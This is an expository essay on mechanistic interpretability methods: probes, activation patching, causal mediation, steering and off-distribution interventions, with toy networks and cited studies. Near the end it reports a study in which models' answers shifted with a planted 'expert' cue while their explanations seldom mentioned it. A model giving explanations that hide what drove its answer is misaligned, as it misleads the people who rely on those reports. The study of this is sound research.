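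A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the information hurt performance.

Two things limit the result about phrases. In these runs, the input included the word BERT was predicting, which makes the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT may have used the information slightly. They also removed the information only at the end of the network, so BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and left behind information that no longer affected its predictions.

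In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could also recover the depth of nesting. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce the model's accuracy.

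The head in the second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the matching open bracket in the main models. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that one connection on the harder versions, accuracy on widely separated brackets fell by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. The attention pattern was thus a good guide to the mechanism here and the depth probe a bad one, but the researchers could not have known which to trust from the recordings alone.

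But interventions on the vectors from which the head computes its attention showed that the directions for depth and distance do help determine where it attends. So "sterile" should describe a signal at a particular place in the network, since the same information may have an effect earlier and persist afterwards.

A probe can also fail on a component that affects the model's answer, so a failed probe doesn't rule a component out. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model they had trained to count shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations for the part of the image covering a single shape, yet replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but replacing the activations could flip the answer.

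Even when a decodable signal affects the output, the probe does not show how. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a language model did worse than chance at choosing between two names. One possible cause was a direction that encodes whether a name has appeared before. If this direction caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0% when the researchers subtracted the direction once, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. The first drop is only 8 of 300 prompts, and the larger subtraction may do damage just because it is large, but neither result supports the idea that the direction caused the errors.

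Neuroscientists have found the same gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. The paper recommends changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected, which activation patching is designed to do.

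### Does a new prompt change the phenomenon?

These experiments treat a change of prompt as a manipulation of the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini object that, on the revised account, the phenomenon is a relation between inputs and outputs, and changing the input leaves that relation intact. A tapped worm does what it was already disposed to do when tapped. Changing the relation, they argue, would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. Similarly, a researcher who replaces "The key" with "The keys" gives the network a different input to the same function, which changes only if the weights change.

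They conclude that the revised criterion lacks the mutual dependence that gave the original its name. In the experiments, the component depends on the input and the output depends on the component, but the component never depends on the phenomenon as a whole.

*The Neuroscience Lens* proposes a test that would meet this objection, which is to train the behaviour away and check whether the component changes. It adds that researchers rarely check this. Its example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should answer "Rebecca". Some attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. The test would check whether those heads stop copying once further training has removed the model's ability to do this task.

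### Training the behaviour away

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, ran very nearly this experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (continued its training) on sets of 6,360 sentences with deliberate errors. The final name was the repeated one in one set, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark", and a random name that had not appeared in another. They then measured how strongly each head attended to each name and how strongly its output favoured that name.

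After five passes through the first set, the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one went from 3.55 to −11.06. A leading name mover, head 9 in layer 9, now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the right one. Other heads that had worked against the right name also reversed. Ablating a third group, which normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name, no longer had a significant effect. After training on random names, the name movers could no longer copy the right name. In both cases, retraining on correct sentences restored the behaviour and the heads' original roles.

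Chhabra and colleagues found most of the changes in heads that already belonged to the known circuit, although a few new heads took on similar roles. They report the same pattern for a second task, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. Versions of GPT-2 that other people had fine-tuned on instructions, mathematics and Wikipedia text serve as a partial control. These models could still identify the indirect object, and their circuits reproduced 97% to 100% of the full model's logit difference, so training in general does not seem to destroy the mechanism.

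This is good evidence that the name movers and the behaviour change together, but it is weaker as a top-down test. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, including those of the name movers, and the behaviour changes as a result. Baumgartner and Gebharter's old objection to CR2 therefore applies again, because the training that changes the whole acts directly on its parts. In effect, the researcher makes many bottom-up changes at once and uses a behavioural target to select them.

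A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because training could abolish the behaviour by adding something late in the network that overrides the answer, leaving every original component unchanged. The first set of sentences taught the model to do the opposite rather than simply removing an ability, so the altered heads may belong to a new mechanism built from the original components. Chhabra and colleagues also trained on a third set, which replaced the second "Mark" with an unrelated name, and found no significant change in the mechanism.

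### The case for varying the input

Craver and colleagues argue that people call a gear part of a stopped clock because they first think of the clock running and then ask which pieces matter to its running. Their account covers particular occurrences of the process that leads from tap to movement. Starting the process makes the phenomenon happen, which is a legitimate way to manipulate it. The experimenter can then see which parts become active during the process.

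The two sides seem to mean different things by "phenomenon". Craver and colleagues mean an episode, such as a worm backing up on one occasion, while Baumgartner and Casini mean the worm's standing disposition to back up when tapped. A tap causes the episode but doesn't change the disposition. Baumgartner and Casini are right that the input experiment doesn't establish a special, non-causal kind of dependence between whole and part, but a test of causal betweenness doesn't need to. A component lies between prompt and answer only if the prompt affects it, and varying the prompt tests that directly, without altering the trained model.

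Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, can change a model's weights along with its behaviour, so it suits questions about how an ability depends on what the model has learned. To test a claim about what an attention head does while the model chooses between "is" and "are", the researcher should switch the subject of the sentence between singular and plural and record the head's activity.

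## Activation patching as both halves in one experiment

Recording an attention head's activations on "The keys" and "The key" shows whether the head responds to the subject's number, but not whether that response affects the verb. Activation patching can show both by inserting the activation recorded on one prompt into a run on the other. It combines the contrasting inputs of a top-down experiment with the overwritten activations of an ablation. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of how language models represent single and multiple entities, still counts it among the foundational techniques of mechanistic interpretability.

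### The procedure

The researcher picks a component, a measure and two prompts. The source is the prompt that supplies the activation, and the base is the prompt whose run the researcher alters. With "The keys" as source and "The key" as base, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the source and store the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the base and record the output.
3. Run the model on the base again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers carry on from there.
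4. Compare the outputs of the two base runs.
5. Repeat for other components, and for many pairs of prompts, and average.

Write s for the source, b for the base, a(s) for the stored activation of component c, and M for the logit difference between "are" and "is". Then:

effect = M(b, c ← a(s)) − M(b)

Effects on different prompts are hard to compare, because the model prefers one verb more strongly in some sentences than in others. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore divide by the whole gap between the unaltered runs:

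normalised effect = [M(b, c ← a(s)) − M(b)] ÷ [M(s) − M(b)]

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on "The keys" and −2 on "The key", and patching a head raises the second value to 1. The effect is 3 out of a possible 5, a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved the logit difference all the way to its value on the source.

A normalised effect near 0.5 can be misleading. If the two logit differences are 3 and −3, a patch that breaks the model and leaves both verbs with the same logit will move the base from −3 to 0, giving an effect of 0.5 even though the patch has conveyed nothing about number. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend checking the scores of the individual answers to catch this, but they still trust the logit difference more than other measures. Probability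 is a worse guide because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The same experiment goes by several names, including causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, and notes that some papers use the first term more broadly, to include ablation or arbitrary changes to an activation. The claim that a patch tests both halves of the criterion applies only to the narrower meaning, in which the inserted value comes from a real run on another input.

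### Breaking and restoring

Researchers usually call the prompt that engages the behaviour "clean" and its partner "corrupted". They can then copy in either direction.

Patching in the breaking direction, or "noising", is the inhibition experiment (CR1i). The source is corrupted and the base is clean. The prompt calls for the behaviour, and the researcher stops the component from responding to it in the usual way and checks whether the behaviour fails. Patching in the restoring direction, or "denoising", is the stimulation experiment (CR1e). The source is clean and the base is corrupted. The researcher gives the component the activity it normally has during the behaviour, without the input that normally causes it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise describe noising as a test of whether the activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising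 as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it.

The match with CR1e is slightly inexact. An untapped worm is at rest, but a language model always has a prompt, and "The key" already provides evidence for "is". A patch from "The keys" has to overcome that evidence as well as supply evidence for "are", so it is a harder test than stimulating a resting worm. The pair of prompts is also symmetric, and any patch that restores "are" also breaks "is".

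A researcher who wants a base closer to a resting state can choose a prompt that does not require the behaviour. For indirect object identification, the clean prompt might be "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing the second "John" with "Alice", which leaves no repeated name for the model to rule out.

### Why one patch tests both halves

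A patch can change the output only if the component's activation differs between the source and base runs. If the activation is the same in both, patching replaces a value with itself, and because a forward pass involves no randomness, the output cannot change.

A non-zero effect therefore establishes two facts together:

- **Input sensitivity.** a(s) ≠ a(b), so the difference between the prompts made a difference to the component.
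- **Output influence.** Moving the component from a(b) to a(s), with the base prompt unchanged, made a difference to the output.

Both facts concern the same two values, and the component takes both on ordinary prompts. Zero ablation shows only that the component influences the output, and zero may be a value the component never takes.

A network with three components shows the contrast. The input x is 0 or 1. The components are A = x, S = x and K = 1, and the output is y = 3AK − 1. Without intervention, y = 2 when x = 1, and y = −1 when x = 0.

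| Component | Activation at x = 0 and x = 1 | y at x = 1 after zeroing | y at x = 1 after patching from x = 0 | y at x = 0 after patching from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| S | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| K | 1, 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

S is a sterile effect, and K is a standing condition like the bicycle's bottom bracket. Recording activations alone would pick out A and S, and zeroing components alone would pick out A and K. Patching in either direction picks out only A.

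Mean ablation falls in between. K averages 1 over the two inputs, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged, just as it barely changed the nearly constant massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied. A averages 0.5, so mean ablation gives y = 0.5. If mean ablation changes the output, the component's activation must vary with the prompt, because otherwise its average would equal its current value. But the change doesn't show which difference between prompts matters, and here mean ablation sets A to 0.5, a value A never takes.

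A single patch covers only part of the revised criterion. CR2\* also requires the experimenter to detect the output, and the procedure already includes unaltered runs on both prompts, which meet that requirement if the model chooses the right verb in each. But the revised criterion requires both inhibition and stimulation, and a single patch is only one bottom-up experiment, so a researcher has to patch in both directions to satisfy it in full.

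A patch that does not change the output is less informative. S and K both score zero, for opposite reasons, and the researcher can tell them apart only by checking the stored activations, which differ between the two runs for S but not for K. K's zero also does not prove that K is outside the mechanism, because patching, like the revised criterion, cannot detect standing conditions.

A large effect also doesn't show that a component is specific to the behaviour. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the first three layers had large effects. They set these layers aside because the first MLP layer strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. The residual stream at the last position after the last layer is an even clearer example. Copying it from the source reproduces the source's answer every time, because the model computes the answer from that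 activation alone. This confirms that the stream lies between prompt and answer, but it explains very little about how the model chooses a verb.

### What the pair of prompts holds constant

Whether a component behaves like A or like K depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can reveal components that deal with one person rather than the other, but not components that represent what the prompts share, such as that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country. In their other example, "The Colosseum is in", patching from a source prompt about the Louvre reveals components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation reveals components that handle the language.

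They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when both words are present there. No other component contributes to the completion. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies one activation from "Nobel Peace" into each of three corrupted prompts, where X and Y are random words.

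| Activation copied from "Nobel Peace" | Into "X Y" | Into "X Peace" | Into "Nobel Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the head | No effect | Restores "Prize" | No effect |
| Initial vector for "Peace" | No effect | No effect | Restores "Prize" |
| The neuron | Restores "Prize" | Restores "Prize" | Restores "Prize" |

Patching the head's output fails to restore the behaviour in the first and last columns, for different reasons. In "X Y", the patch supplies "Nobel", but the neuron also needs "Peace", which is missing. In "Nobel Y", the head was already supplying "Nobel", so the patch changes nothing. Patching the neuron works in every column because its stored activation already reflects everything computed before it. A late component can therefore restore a behaviour by itself without being the only part of the mechanism or the most interesting one.

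Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the choice between patching and ablation as a trade-off. Patching between minimally different prompts is precise but misses many relevant components. Ablating with a constant finds more of them, but also finds some that aren't of interest. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the score of "is" relative to "are", although the neuron carries no general information about agreement. If the neuron responds equally to "dog" and "dogs", patching between prompts that differ only in those words will leave it out.

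A patching experiment also establishes an effect only for the prompts that the researcher tried. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If the model refuses after a researcher changes an activation, that supports the claim that the change produces refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the same change would work against a new kind of attack.

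### When the two directions disagree

Breaking and restoring can give different answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits. In both circuits, A and B are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. In an AND circuit the output is on only if both are on, and in an OR circuit it is on if either is.

| Circuit | Turn A off in the clean run (breaking) | Turn A on in the corrupted run (restoring) |
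|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Output goes off | Output stays off |
| A OR B | Output stays on | Output comes on |

In the AND circuit, restoring A alone doesn't restore the output because B is still off, and in the OR circuit, breaking A alone doesn't break the output because B is still on. The same is true of B, so a researcher who patched one component at a time, in only one direction, could miss both components.

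The pair of kidneys that Craver and colleagues use as a counterexample works like the OR circuit. Removing one kidney corresponds to a breaking patch, and transplanting one corresponds to a restoring patch. Giving one working kidney to a person who has none restores control of the blood's concentration, so each kidney would pass the restoring test. Patching in both directions can therefore identify some redundant parts that inhibition alone would miss, although a component that passes in only one direction still doesn't satisfy the revised criterion as written.

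Language models can contain redundant "backup" heads that contribute little in a normal run but take over when an earlier head fails. A breaking patch on the earlier head therefore understates its normal contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, which would leave about 30% visible. That is usually enough to notice, but ranking components by effect size would place the earlier head too low.

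### Causal mediation

Statisticians ask a similar question about people, such as how much of the drop in blood pressure from an exercise programme is due to weight loss. Weight is the mediator in this example. The natural indirect effect is how much blood pressure would change if people skipped the programme but had the weight it would have given them. The natural direct effect is how much blood pressure would change if they took the programme but kept the weight they would have had without it.

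For a change of prompt from x₀ to x₁ and a component c with activation a, the definitions become:

- total effect = M(x₁) − M(x₀)
- natural indirect effect = M(x₀, c ← a(x₁)) − M(x₀)
- natural direct effect = M(x₁, c ← a(x₀)) − M(x₀)

The natural indirect effect is the effect of a restoring patch with source x₁ and base x₀. Statisticians cannot observe it in a single person, who would have to take the programme and skip it at the same time, so they estimate it from groups using assumptions. In a network, a researcher can calculate it for a single pair of prompts by running the model three times.

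The breaking patch lowers the output by M(x₁) − M(x₁, c ← a(x₀)). Subtracting this drop from the total effect gives the natural direct effect. If the component's contribution simply adds to those of other components, breaking and restoring have effects of the same size, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. These equalities can fail when components interact. If the output of the AND and OR circuits is scored as 1 for on and 0 for off, the total effect is 1 in each. For component A, the indirect and direct effects are both 0 in the AND circuit and both 1 in the OR circuit, where they sum to 2. The two directions of patching disagree because each measures A's influence with B in a different state.

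The statistical definitions are older than their use in interpretability. James Robins and Sander Greenland wrote about direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Judea Pearl gave them a general form in 2001. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of it to argue that GPT models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's vectors, whereas Vig and colleagues had swapped words.

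In current papers, "indirect effect" does not always mean the natural one. The definition that Mueller and colleagues give allows any replacement value, including an average or zero:

indirect effect = M(x) − M(x, c ← v)

This is also the formula for an ablation. If v is zero, a non-zero result shows that the component influences the output but not whether it is sensitive to the input, as was the case for K. A reader has to check where v came from to know whether a reported indirect effect covers both halves.

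Mediation also connects patching to the philosophical account. Craver and colleagues write that constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation. They cite Pearl and take the agreement between his mathematics and their reconstruction of laboratory practice as a sign that they are on the right track. If they are right, a non-zero natural indirect effect is very direct evidence that a component is constitutively relevant, because it measures the relation that makes that claim true.

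Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, objects that reducing constitutive relations to causal mediation gives up the distinctive content that the notion of constitution was supposed to provide. Like Baumgartner and Casini's objection that the revision loses mutual dependence, this objection matters little for patching, which tests only for mediation.

### A structure that passes every test without carrying any influence

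The two-path system of Baumgartner and Casini, which meets all four conditions of the revised criterion by accident, is a useful test for patching as well. The input ψ_in can reach the output ψ_out through two intermediate variables, φ and ω. There is also a background context, which can be 1, 2 or 3. All the other variables are 0 or 1, and three rules govern them:

- ω = 1 exactly when ψ_in = 1.
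- φ = 1 exactly when the context is 1, or the context is 3 and ψ_in = 1.
- ψ_out = 1 exactly when the context is 1 and both φ and ω are 1, or the context is 2 and φ is 1, or the context is 3 and ω is 1.

These rules settle what happens in all six situations. The last column gives the output when an experimenter forces φ to its opposite value.

| Context | ψ_in | ω | φ | ψ_out | ψ_out with φ reversed |
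|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An unlucky experimenter could run each experiment in a different context. In context 1, turning the input on and forcing φ to 0 stops the output, so CR1i holds. In context 2, forcing φ to 1 produces the output, so CR1e holds. In context 3, turning the input on produces both φ and the output, so CR2\* holds. The values of φ are the same throughout, so Matching holds too. Yet the input affects φ only in context 3, and φ affects the output only in contexts 1 and 2, so a change in the input does not travel through φ to the output in any context.

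Baumgartner and Casini do not discuss activation patching, but their rules determine what its results would be. Suppose the source and base runs come from the same context, one with the input on and the other with it off. In contexts 1 and 2, φ has the same value in both runs, so a patch replaces it with itself. In context 3 the values differ, but reversing φ does not change the output. All six patches, two in each context, therefore have zero effect. Patching gives the right answer where the four separate conditions gave the wrong one, because a patch has an effect only if φ responds to the input and influences the output in the same context.

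That protection disappears if the source comes from a different context. Let the base be context 1 with the input on, where φ = 1 and the output is 1. Let the source be context 3 with the input off, where φ = 0. Copying φ from the source into the base turns the output off. φ carries none of the input's influence, but it is easy to conclude that it does, because the experiment looks just like a breaking patch, with the input on in one run and off in the other. Of the 24 possible patches between different contexts, 9 change the output.

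These 9 patches correctly show that a difference between the two runs affects the output through φ. That difference is the context, and the mistake is to attribute its effect to the input, which also changed.

As a remedy, Baumgartner and Casini recommend holding the context steady and blocking the other path. The experimenter fixes ω at its value for the original input, then changes the input and observes the output. For this system, the procedure is equivalent to patching within a context. Fixing ω at 0 and turning the input on gives φ its input-on value while ω keeps its input-off value. A restoring patch produces the same combination by leaving the input off and copying φ from the input-on run. Since the output depends only on φ, ω and the context, the two procedures must give the same output.

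For a language model with fixed weights, the context is the rest of the prompt. Suppose a head responds to whether a sentence is a question but not to the subject's number, and affects the scores of "are" and "is" differently. Patching it between "The keys" and "The key" has no effect, because both begin statements. Patching from "Did the key" instead changes the head's activation and may change the logit difference. A researcher thinking only about number would then add the head to the mechanism for agreement. To avoid this mistake, researchers write pairs that differ in one word, and Zhang and Nanda replace important words with similar ones of the same token length.

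Some applications lack such closely matched pairs. *reward-lens* (2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. The software uses the preferred and rejected answers as the two inputs, and the paper notes that preference data already contain these pairs. But two answers to the same question can differ in length, tone and accuracy. The software copies activations position by position over the length that the answers share, so the twentieth token of one may have little relation to the twentieth token of the other. A large effect shows that the component transmits some difference between the answers, but not necessarily the quality that led people to prefer one of them.

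A control can help when the pair isn't minimal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated states as a comparison and repeating the experiment on families of prompts that weren't used in the original search. For agreement, a good comparison is a source that changes the context but keeps the number, such as "Did the keys" for the base "The keys". If that patch moves the logit difference as much as "Did the key" does, the head's effect has little to do with whether the subject is singular or plural.

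## Whether the imposed activity matches the activity that occurs naturally

Patching gives a component a value that it took on a real prompt, but other interventions can give it values that no prompt would produce. The matching condition is meant to exclude interventions that do this. Craver and colleagues added it to handle cases such as making a neuron that normally fires in bursts fire steadily at 80 Hz, or stimulating the neuron ALML so strongly that it dies.

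A similar mismatch can arise in a network. Suppose a neuron has the value 0.3 on "The key" and 2.1 on "The keys", and never exceeds 3 on any prompt. A later neuron raises the logit for "are", but only when the first neuron exceeds 5. A researcher who sets the first neuron to 10 will raise the logit for "are" relative to "is", although the first neuron never affects the verb through the later neuron when the network runs normally.

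This neuron belongs to the mechanism if a component only has to lie on a causal path, but not on the stricter reading that Baumgartner and Casini distinguish, which requires some actual effect to travel the whole path. Matching helps to detect such cases. The stricter reading suits interpretability better because researchers usually want to know how a model answers real prompts.

### Steering

A researcher steers a model by adding a chosen direction v to its activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. This is a stimulation experiment, like stimulating the neuron ALML with current. To check whether the added vector is a natural size, the researcher can compare the length of αv with the length of the change in activation between two matched prompts, only one of which calls for the steered behaviour.

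In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made this comparison for a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. Each prompt contained worked examples followed by a query. It was paired with a prompt in which the examples' answers were shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated the task. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change between paired prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

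The table shows how much each intervention on the shuffled prompts favoured the right answer. A score of 1 means the intervention had as much effect as patching the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steer, with the vector shrunk to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
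| Steer at the usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add other directions as long as the steering vector | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

Steering therefore failed the range test by a wide margin, and it stopped working when its size was natural. Copying in the real activation at that layer also had almost no effect, so the steering vector was not simply restoring the model's normal activity there. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and chose settings where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical.

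Other work also suggests limits on steering strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that weak boosts have little effect and strong ones make the output incoherent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of capability to activations leaving the region they normally occupy, though its model assumes this and the paper does not measure it. Direction matters too, because natural activations may lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along a curve fitted to natural activations kept predictions closer to the target distribution than steering in a straight line did.

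It is harder to check whether the imposed activity is of the right kind, but another experiment by Shih and colleagues suggests a practical test. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then flipped the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

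The later computation thus used the imposed value as it would use a natural one, which is a reasonable standard for "same kind". In the first version, a steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, almost as often as the successful edit, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions that edit used. The two interventions therefore had similar effects on the output but changed the model's internal activity in different ways.

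### Random noise

Researchers also add random noise to activations to destroy the information they carry, as Kevin Meng and colleagues did with the subject's vectors. This is an inhibition experiment. The more noise they add, the more widely the activations vary. Independent noise with the same standard deviation as the natural values multiplies the overall standard deviation by √2, or about 1.41. Noise with three times that standard deviation multiplies it by √10, or about 3.2.

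Even modest noise generally produces a kind of activity that doesn't occur naturally, because it disrupts the relationships between activations. Suppose two neurons always have equal values and a later neuron responds to the difference between them. The later neuron is inactive on every prompt, but adding independent noise to the first two will activate it. If the behaviour then fails, the researcher cannot tell whether the model lost information it needed or the newly active neuron interfered. Researchers can look for this problem by comparing the correlations between activations before and after adding noise.

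Random changes can also favor a particular answer. In the Qwen experiment, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector produced 17.5% of the reference gain towards the right answer.

### Real values in combinations that never occur

Patching from a real run keeps the patched component within its natural range, but the rest of the network still has values from the base prompt. This combination may never occur when the model runs without patching.

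In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a simple case to prove that patching can produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. More generally, patching is certain to stay within the natural set only if every combination of the values each neuron can take already occurs naturally.

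Another of their examples shows how this can mislead. A network gives a positive or negative answer according to the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every natural input, h₁ and h₂ are equal and their effects on y cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes y from 1 to −1, even though h₃ and h₄ alone determine y on natural inputs. Checking h₁ and h₂ together would show that they are no longer equal, which a check of h₂ against its usual range would miss.

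By the standard of causal mediation, h₂ arguably still lies between input and output, because it transmits an influence that h₁ always cancels. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that h₂ normally determines the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but patching can produce unnatural combinations of activations whenever components vary together.

### Harmless and misleading departures

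Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods in Llama-based models with seven or eight billion parameters: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching in learned subspaces. They measured how far the resulting activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in a baseline comparison between natural activations.

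An imposed state can be far from the natural states without making the experiment misleading. In another small network, a state of four numbers feeds three hidden units, whose sum is the score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show the result of adding this vector to each B state.

| State | Four numbers | Hidden units | Score |
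|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, steered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, steered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions change the answer to A, and both create unnatural states. The first changes the answer only through the third hidden unit, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The second gives the hidden units the same values they have for a natural A input, so its departure from natural activity is harmless. An unnatural state can also leave the answer unchanged on the tested prompts but change it on others.

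They therefore recommend reporting how far interventions depart from natural activations and testing the interventions in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows both recommendations. It reports that its patched states stay within the variation the model shows across prompts. It uses results from stronger edits only for comparison and ignores the absolute size of their effects.

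The *reward-lens* software tries to automate the check by measuring a patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average scaled by the natural variation in each direction, and flagging values above 2. Unless the software adjusts for the number of dimensions, this threshold is far too low. For normally distributed activations with 768 dimensions, the typical distance is about √768 ≈ 28, so nearly every natural activation would be flagged. The software also labels a flagged activation "pernicious" if its patch has a large effect, but patching a component that belongs to the mechanism should also have a large effect.

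### Planting hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify misleading successes by creating cases where they knew the answer. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can activate when an intervention pushes the network further than those prompts do.

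Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". When an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Each detector's score is how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance from the nearest natural activation never scored above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

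Liu and Chen had more success looking later in the network. They reran each intervention while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. But when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some cases but wasn't reliable.

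In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their usual ranges. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary experiments, although the check can miss unnatural combinations of values within those ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, one method searched for an effective direction after excluding the directions that carry grammatical number. About 30% of its successes on agreement depended on later neurons leaving their usual ranges.

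### Edits without a strength setting

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard of evidence whose main test doesn't require the researcher to choose how strong the intervention should be. Eftekharizadeh investigates whether a model draws on the cause of its answer when it later explains that answer. Before each multiple-choice question, a sentence stated that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

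Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction v, of length 1, that distinguishes the expert's choice of one wrong option from another. If h is the activation in the original run and h′ the activation when the expert names the other option, the test allows two edits:

- **Erase:** h becomes h − (h·v)v, as in amnesic probing.
- **Install:** h becomes h + (h′·v − h·v)v.

Installing sets the activation's value along v to one the model reached on the other prompt, so it satisfies the range requirement in that direction. Erasing sets that value to zero, which may lie outside the natural range, as it can in zero ablation. Neither edit guarantees that the whole state is natural.

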